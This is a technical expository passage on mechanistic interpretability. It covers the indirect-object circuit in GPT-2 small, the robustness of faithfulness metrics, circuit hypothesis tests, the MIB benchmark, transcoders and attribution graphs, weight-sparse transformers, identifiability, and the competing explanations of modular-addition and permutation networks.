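Path patching comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), an attempt to explain from input to output how GPT-2 small solves the indirect-object task from the previous section. Each sentence mentions Mary once and John twice, and ends just as John gives something to someone, so the right completion is "Mary". The model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average logit difference over all of them is 3.56. A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which of the model's 144 attention heads do something like this.

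### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each sentence, they made a second one with the same structure but three unrelated names, so that nothing in it points to an answer. Then, one head at a time, they replaced only the head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on the second sentence. Doing this to any of three late heads sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads attend mostly to "Mary", and the researchers guessed that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check, they applied each head's weights to the model's state at a name and looked at which tokens scored highest. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers.

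Wang and colleagues also investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Where a head attends depends on how well a query, computed at the current token, matches a key at each earlier token. The researchers patched only the paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads that affected where the name movers attended. Without the signal from these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". Tracing the circuit back another step, the researchers found heads that respond to the repeated name.

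| Heads | Active at | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The token after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | The second "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | The last token | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | The last token | Copy the name they attend to |
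| Negative name movers | The last token | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | The last token | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The signal from the second "John" could be the name itself or the position where the name first occurred. Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences where only the name or only the position had changed. Changing the position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name had less than 8%, so the duplicate-token and induction heads mainly pass on the position. The evidence for some other roles is thinner, and Wang and colleagues say they skipped several checks on these two classes of heads for lack of time.

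The researchers found the backup heads by accident, when removing all the name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%. This was an early case of the self-repair described in the previous section.

The finished circuit has 26 heads. If each head is counted only at the tokens where it acts, the circuit contains 1.1% of all pairs of heads and positions. This figure understates the circuit's size because Wang and colleagues left every MLP in place, and the model can't do the task if they remove all the MLPs after the first layer.

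### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test a circuit $C$, Wang and colleagues ran the model $M$ with every head outside $C$ fixed at its average over the sentences with three unrelated names. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference that remains. A circuit is faithful if

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. For the 26 heads it is 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

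A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both lose the same heads. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without $K$. Minimality requires every head $v$ in the circuit to matter in at least one situation. There must be some set $K$ of the circuit's other heads for which

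$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Suppose a model has two separate groups of heads, A and B, either of which can produce a logit difference of 4 alone. The model also has an idle head that does nothing.

| Proposed circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No: without A, the circuit scores 0 and the model 4 | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
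| A, B and the idle head | Yes | Yes | No: removing the idle head never changes anything |

The set $K$ is needed for minimality because removing a head from A has an effect only after B has been removed.

The circuit in GPT-2 small is faithful but not complete. The gap was small when Wang and colleagues chose $K$ at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, adding one head to $K$ at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference. They couldn't interpret most of the sets this search found. Every head passed the minimality test, but the test only required a change of 1% of the logit difference in a situation chosen for that head.

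They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so the faithfulness score alone would have favoured it over the full circuit, even though it was the worse explanation. Its incompleteness was easier to show, because removing random sets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the circuit left the model performing much better.

If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues also tested this prediction by inserting "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with only 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

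### What the 87% depends on

The 87% score depends on how the test is run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, ran it in other reasonable ways and got scores from below 0% to above 100%.

Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections, or edges, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual edges instead, the scores rose substantially. Scores fell when they replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of averages, and when they ablated heads at every token instead of only outside the positions named in the circuit. Ablating edges at specific positions, the combination closest to the original hypothesis, gave a median score well over 100%. A score that high is also a failure, because the circuit then favours the right name more strongly than the model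 does.

Even the order of averaging affects the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, which gives a score of 100%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before taking the percentage. Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores, and that scores for single prompts varied widely. A few were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero. The scores vary widely even apart from these outliers, and a circuit whose errors cancel across prompts does not account for the model's behavior on each one.

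Some of these choices change what the test measures. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, which computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, and the connection is left out of the circuit, but setting the activation to zero (zero ablation) destroys the position information, so the connection is included. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of this circuit because researchers had defined the correct circuit with zero ablation but searched with replacement. With replacement used for both steps, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

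In the indirect-object task, researchers using zero ablation would also be looking for the parts that make the model output a name at all. With mean ablation, they take that behavior as given and look for the parts that choose between names. Both are reasonable to study, but a faithfulness score is hard to interpret if the ablation method isn't reported.

### Testing circuits as hypotheses

A score of 87% also leaves open how good is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the requirements into statistical tests with a pass or fail:

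- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs. Shi and colleagues allowed 40% to 60%.
- **Independence:** after removing the circuit, the rest of the model's score on an input should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

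The tests covered two circuits compiled by hand and four that researchers had discovered in trained models. Among the discovered circuits, the induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
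|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits show that a real circuit can pass the tests. The induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers, and the two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

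Both passes and failures need careful interpretation. A circuit passes when the test doesn't reject the hypothesis that it meets the ideal, so a small sample makes passing easier, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit passes. The equivalence test also counts only whether the circuit or the model does better on each input, not by how much. A circuit that does slightly worse than the model on every input therefore fails, while one that does much better on some inputs and much worse on others can pass.

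Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, which is an easier test to pass. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. These results show that the circuits are not arbitrary selections, though they may include unnecessary parts or miss something.

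Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage caused by removing a circuit is not enough to judge it. In the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the circuit when they ablated by swapping in activations from a changed prompt. The effect disappeared with zero ablation.

### A benchmark for search methods

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand. Automatic methods score every edge and keep the best ones, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare them. It covers the indirect-object task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four language models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Faithfulness is now a ratio,

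$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. To avoid depending on one circuit size, Mueller and colleagues build circuits $C_k$ that contain a fraction $k$ of the edges and combine the results:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR rewards components that help with the task, so higher is better. It can exceed 1, for example if a circuit leaves out the negative name movers. CMD measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so zero is ideal. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task. For that model, they report the probability that a method ranks a real edge above a false one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

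| Method | CMD, indirect object, GPT-2 small | CMD, hard science questions, Llama | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | not run | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate for each edge | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Same, averaged over several steps between two inputs | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Gradient estimate for whole components | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

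The fourth method did best on average across the benchmark. Surprisingly, exact patching had the lowest CMD in GPT-2 but did worse than guessing on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave it too few examples because it is slow, and that scoring edges one at a time misses their joint effects. The two results show that CMD can't replace testing against a known circuit, but because they come from different models, they don't prove that a circuit can score well on CMD and contain the wrong edges.

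CMD also gives little weight to differences in size among small circuits. Its integral weights the range from 50% to 100% of the edges as much as everything below it. A method whose circuits recover nothing at 2% of the edges and everything from 5% upwards would score about 0.03, like the good methods in the table. The difference between 0.1% and 2% of the edges hardly affects the score, though it may matter a great deal for an explanation that a person can read.

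A separate track of the benchmark tests how well methods locate an intermediate variable, such as the carried digit in a sum. Distributed alignment search, which uses trained directions, did best, and SAE features did no better than the raw coordinates.

Later in 2025, three teams entered eight new circuit-finding methods in a shared task on the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report uneven gains from averaging several methods' scores and from discarding edges whose effect changed sign across resamples of the data. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the resampling method reduced CMD from 0.03 to 0.02, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the simple gradient estimate.

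The indirect-object task is becoming less useful for testing AI agents that search for circuits, because an agent that remembers the published circuit can name the right heads without running an experiment. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit and identifies individual heads by number.

### From transcoders to attribution graphs

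Attention heads are large components with many jobs, and the indirect-object circuit says almost nothing about the MLPs. SAE features are finer, but the link between a feature before an MLP and one after it runs through thousands of neurons and changes with the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this by imitating the MLP's computation. An SAE rebuilds its own input, whereas a transcoder receives the MLP's input $x$ and predicts its output:

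$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2$ plus a sparsity penalty on $z$ like an SAE's. Each feature $i$ has a direction $e_i$ that it reads from and a direction $d_i$ that it writes to. Through the residual stream, an earlier feature $i$ contributes

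$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to a later feature $j$. The dot product is fixed once training ends, and only $z_i$ depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 features of each kind without knowing which method had produced them, and found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed this into Anthropic's method for explaining a single output. Their cross-layer transcoder has features that read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a *replacement model*. The largest one built for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so that easy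 tokens would not inflate the figure.

A model that is wrong half the time cannot explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at each layer and token, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model is built to give exactly the original output, so the match is not evidence that it works in the same way as the original model.

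With these parts frozen, one feature affects the next linearly. The attribution graph has nodes for the input tokens, active features, errors and possible outputs. The edge from $s$ to $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total strength of the linear paths between them. A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The researchers take the sizes of the edges, scale them so that each node's incoming edges sum to 1, and collect them in a matrix $A$. They then add up the influence along paths of every length:

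$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Keeping only the nodes that most influence the output typically leaves a tenth of them and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one pathway that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9". Ameisen and colleagues tested this by setting groups of features in the original model to the negative of their usual values. Reversing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, which is consistent with it adding 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, while adding 6 and 6 would have given 92. The results therefore support the separation of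 the pathways better than they support this explanation of how the model computed the last digit.

These interventions can show that the graph is wrong about the original model, but they are a coarse test. The researchers usually changed several features at once, kept attention frozen, and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. In a broader check, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When the researchers made the same change in the corrected replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably in later layers.

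In the companion paper on Haiku, the same team reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the published account covers only part of the mechanism.

Frozen attention causes some of the failures. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. The graph leaves out the interesting step, in which a head finds "Sally" by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt". An attribution graph would probably also miss most of the indirect-object circuit, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

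In other cases, error nodes hide the explanation. When Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so nobody could trace where the refusal began. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a model may answer a question because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features.

### Models trained to have small circuits

Transcoders approximate a finished model, so there is always some doubt about how accurate they are. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained models that would be easier to analyze. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

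The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that kept the loss at 0.15 when everything else was fixed at its average. A channel is one coordinate of the residual stream or of an attention head, and an edge is one non-zero weight. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

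The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the quote and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, which leaves little room for another mechanism.

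Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, then checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the model should wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket. The intact network did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This seems to be the strongest evidence in the study, because Gao and colleagues predicted the failure from the circuit before they tested for it.

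The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day. The bracket circuit was already much less isolated, with 283 connections from its main channels to the rest of the network and another 1,217 from parts omitted from the description. They say mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, included one of their coding models and found that a substantial fraction of its non-zero weights could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models.

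Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

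To learn about an existing dense model, researchers trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other before every attention and MLP block. They then changed one channel in the sparse model and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. Changing the channel for quote type made a four-layer dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In a second test, changing a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

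This evidence covers only two hand-picked channels in a small model. Successful steering doesn't show that the dense model normally uses those directions, and Gao and colleagues didn't show that the dense model's weights form the same circuit. For larger models, they suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal.

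## Can rival explanations pass the same tests?

Passing a test supports an explanation only if rival explanations would have failed it. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the available data allow only one value for it. Interpretability researchers have borrowed the term and call an explanation identifiable if the evidence rules out the other candidates. Explanations can fail to be identifiable even in a network with just two internal parts.

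### Two pathways to one answer

Méloux and colleagues give an example in which the input $X$ is 0 or 1. Parts A and B each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals $X$. To test a circuit, the researcher keeps its parts and sets the others to 0.

| Circuit | $X=0$ | $X=1$ | $X=0$, A forced to 1 | $X=0$, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (the full network) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
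| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without the forced values, all three circuits are perfectly faithful. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the true one, which has both parts, and leaves A alone and B alone. Simplicity can't distinguish those two, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. Forcing each part to 1 identifies the true circuit, because only the circuit with both parts then matches the network. The completeness test from the previous section would also reject the circuits with only one part.

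The network in this case has two sufficient pathways, so researchers need to intervene in more ways to tell them apart. Méloux and colleagues add that in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate the pathways. With probes, the problem is usually that many classifiers fit the same labels, and the remedy is to restrict which classifiers are allowed.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

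In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the rival explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The researchers ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each circuit by labeling every neuron with a logic gate whose values matched the neuron's activity. They found 45,543 such interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

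The same neuron can receive different labels depending on the threshold above which a researcher counts it as "on". Suppose its activity is 0.1 for the inputs (0, 0), 0.5 for (0, 1), 0.6 for (1, 0) and 0.9 for (1, 1). With a threshold of 0.3, the neuron computes "at least one input is 1". With a threshold of 0.55 it copies the first input, and with 0.8 it computes "both inputs are 1".

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for where the network might be running it. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accepts either case. Both algorithms had perfect matches in the same network under the swapping test described below, for a total of 159.

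Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to fit many tasks into their weights, but they are also much larger. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

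The count of 85 circuits probably overstates the disagreement. The search did not require circuits to be minimal, so some may differ only by a connection that does nothing. Still, Méloux and colleagues report that more than one circuit remained when they selected only the sparsest.

They leave open whether uniqueness matters, and point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make identical predictions. I would not rely on that comparison for circuits, because two circuits usually imply different predictions about which neuron's removal would change the answer, and researchers can test those predictions by removing the neuron.

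### Swapping intermediate results

The swapping test comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm describes a complicated system. Roughly, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the network's states can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

Take a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes $s = x_1 + x_2$, stores $s$ in some group of neurons, and then adds $x_3$. To test this, the researcher patches those neurons' values from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6. Different hypotheses about what the neurons hold predict different outputs:

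| What the neurons hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 12 | 12 |
| $x_2 + x_3$ | 12 | 15 |
| $x_1$ only | 9 | 9 |
| The total | 15 | 18 |

The first source cannot separate the top two hypotheses, because $9 + 3$ and $1 + 11$ are both 12. The second source can. Researchers therefore use many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the fraction of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

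$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{network}(b_n;\, h \leftarrow h(s_n)) = \text{algorithm}(b_n;\, v \leftarrow v(s_n))\right]$$

Here $b_n$ and $s_n$ are the base and source inputs, $h$ is the chosen part of the network's state, and $v$ is the variable it supposedly holds.

The variable may not correspond to whole neurons. Distributed alignment search, which trained the patching directions discussed earlier, therefore applies a reversible map $\phi$ to the state, swaps some of the resulting coordinates and maps back with $\phi^{-1}$. Usually $\phi$ is a linear map that can only rotate or reflect the space, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that restriction.

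### Maps that can fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of almost any network that solves that task. Their main assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same state at any layer, that some state at each layer can produce each output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

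If every input has its own state, the state identifies the input, and a complicated enough map can use it as the key to a lookup table. For each swap, the map can then supply whatever state makes the later layers produce the answer the algorithm requires. A match obtained this way is not evidence that the network itself implements the algorithm.

The theorem only shows that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train them. In the indirect-object task, their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names in the sentence followed the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map scored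 almost perfectly at every stage of training.

In a task that compares pairs of vectors, Sutter and colleagues could not fit one of their three candidate algorithms, which just copies the first input to an intermediate variable. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. They think the non-linear map was too small.

The natural response is to restrict the maps, and linear maps may be appropriate where a researcher has reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. That reason must come from separate evidence, because a test that assumes linear storage can't also establish it, and there is good evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. Researchers faced the same choice when they debated how powerful a probe should be, and they didn't settle that debate either.

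Even so, two results from Sutter and colleagues suggest practical checks. With linear maps, the IIA in the largest model roughly followed the model's ability and came close to 100% only after full training. The learned map also failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. Testing on a random network and with new names would therefore have exposed most of the spurious matches, without any theory of how networks store information. They are more cautious about the linear result, which they find intuitively suggestive but cannot justify formally, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

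### Clocks and pizzas

The best-documented disputes between rival explanations concern small networks that do modular addition, because researchers can check every possible input. The network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and has to give the remainder of $a + b$ after division by $p$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, $p = 12$ and $10 + 3 = 1$.

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned this for $p = 113$. It placed each number on a circle, as $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ with $w = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$, and then added the angles using the identities from school trigonometry:

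$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

and the matching one for the sine. The score for each candidate answer $c$ was proportional to $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. The network used several circles, with different values of $k$, and added up their scores.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the clock and found another that begins with the same circles. It averages the two points instead of adding their angles:

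$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint's direction depends on $a+b$, so the network only needs to work out which slice of the disc it falls in. This is the pizza. Its weakness is that the midpoint of two opposite numbers is the centre of the circle, where there is no direction to read. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. The pizza's score is therefore

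$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

A plot of the circular embeddings, the first thing one would notice, is equally good evidence for the clock and pizza algorithms. Zhong and colleagues distinguished them by testing predictions on which they differ. The score of the right answer should depend on the distance between $a$ and $b$ only in the pizza. The clock also has to multiply its inputs, so a small change to $a$ and the same change to $b$ should generally affect the score differently, while in the pizza they should have the same effect. For $p = 59$, the similarity between the two effects was 99% in a transformer with fixed, uniform attention and 33% in an ordinary one. The scores of the fixed-attention network depended on the distance, and those of the ordinary one mostly did not. So the fixed-attention network used the pizza algorithm, and the ordinary one appeared to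 use the clock.

Zhong and colleagues also reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time and fitted both formulas to its scores. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have seemed like decent support for the clock. The two formulas differ only by the factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, and their squared correlation over all inputs and candidate answers is $8/\pi^2$, or about 0.81. The clock formula would therefore explain about 81% of the variance even if the scores followed the pizza formula exactly.

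That network got only 32.8% of sums right with one circle but 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. They liken it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and combining a few circles identifies the right one. The theory predicts that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$, and this held for clocks, pizzas and networks without attention.

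The earlier distinction can still be correct. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations depend on the level of abstraction, so one network can have several. "It combines evidence from several circles" and "it averages two points on each circle" can both be true, but only the second, more detailed description predicts which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

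### The dispute over permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. A network that learns this group receives two rearrangements, $a$ and $b$, and must output the single rearrangement $ab$ that has the same effect as performing both.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm for every group that includes the clock as a special case. It relies on a representation, which assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each operation so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining operations. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by

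$$\text{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is largest when $c = ab$, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$. In their main network, scores calculated from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and discarding the rest of the logits reduced the test loss.

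Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They found that the signal a neuron received from each rearrangement took only a few distinct values. In a typical case, the value depended only on which object the rearrangement put in a certain place, or on where it put a certain object. They concluded that the network was checking conditions such as whether the result puts object 5 first. When a condition is met, the signals from the two inputs cancel. There are 25 such conditions, one for each pairing of five objects with five places, and together they identify the result. The rearrangements that meet a given condition form a set called a coset.

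Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, apart from a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They also showed that the correlation with the traces could not distinguish the two accounts, because the number of cosets that $ab$ and $c$ share also correlates with the traces. To test their own account, they removed every neuron that did not respond to cosets, and accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. They then altered the networks in ways that should or should not matter if the coset account is correct.

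All the results matched the predictions. But in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, that group has no useful cosets, so those networks cannot be using the coset algorithm.

| Intervention | Accuracy, rearrangements | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
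| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's signal | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The last intervention, replacing ReLU with the absolute value, had seemed the most informative. It lowered the loss, which Stander and colleagues called "a very strange property" that the matrix multiplication account did not predict. But it also lowered the loss for addition modulo 53. This happens because $\text{ReLU}(x) = (x + |x|)/2$, and the contributions from the $x/2$ part cancel when summed over neurons. Taking the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the useful signal, an effect that does not depend on cosets. The coset account passed these tests, which could have refuted it, but other accounts would have passed them too.

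Wu and colleagues concluded that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly and missed how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices of a representation shuffle a small set $\mathcal{B}$ of vectors, much as the symmetries of a tetrahedron shuffle its corners. Each neuron handles a pair of these vectors, $b$ and $b'$, and together they give a candidate answer $z$ for inputs $x$ and $y$ the score

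$$-\sum_{b,\,b' \in \mathcal{B}} b^\top \rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\, b' \;\text{ReLU}\left[a^\top(b - b')\right]$$

where $a$ is now a fixed vector. When $z$ is correct, the matrix in the middle is the identity, and $b^\top b'$ is largest where $b = b'$. In exactly those terms the ReLU is zero. The right answer thus avoids the heaviest penalties, and wrong answers generally don't.

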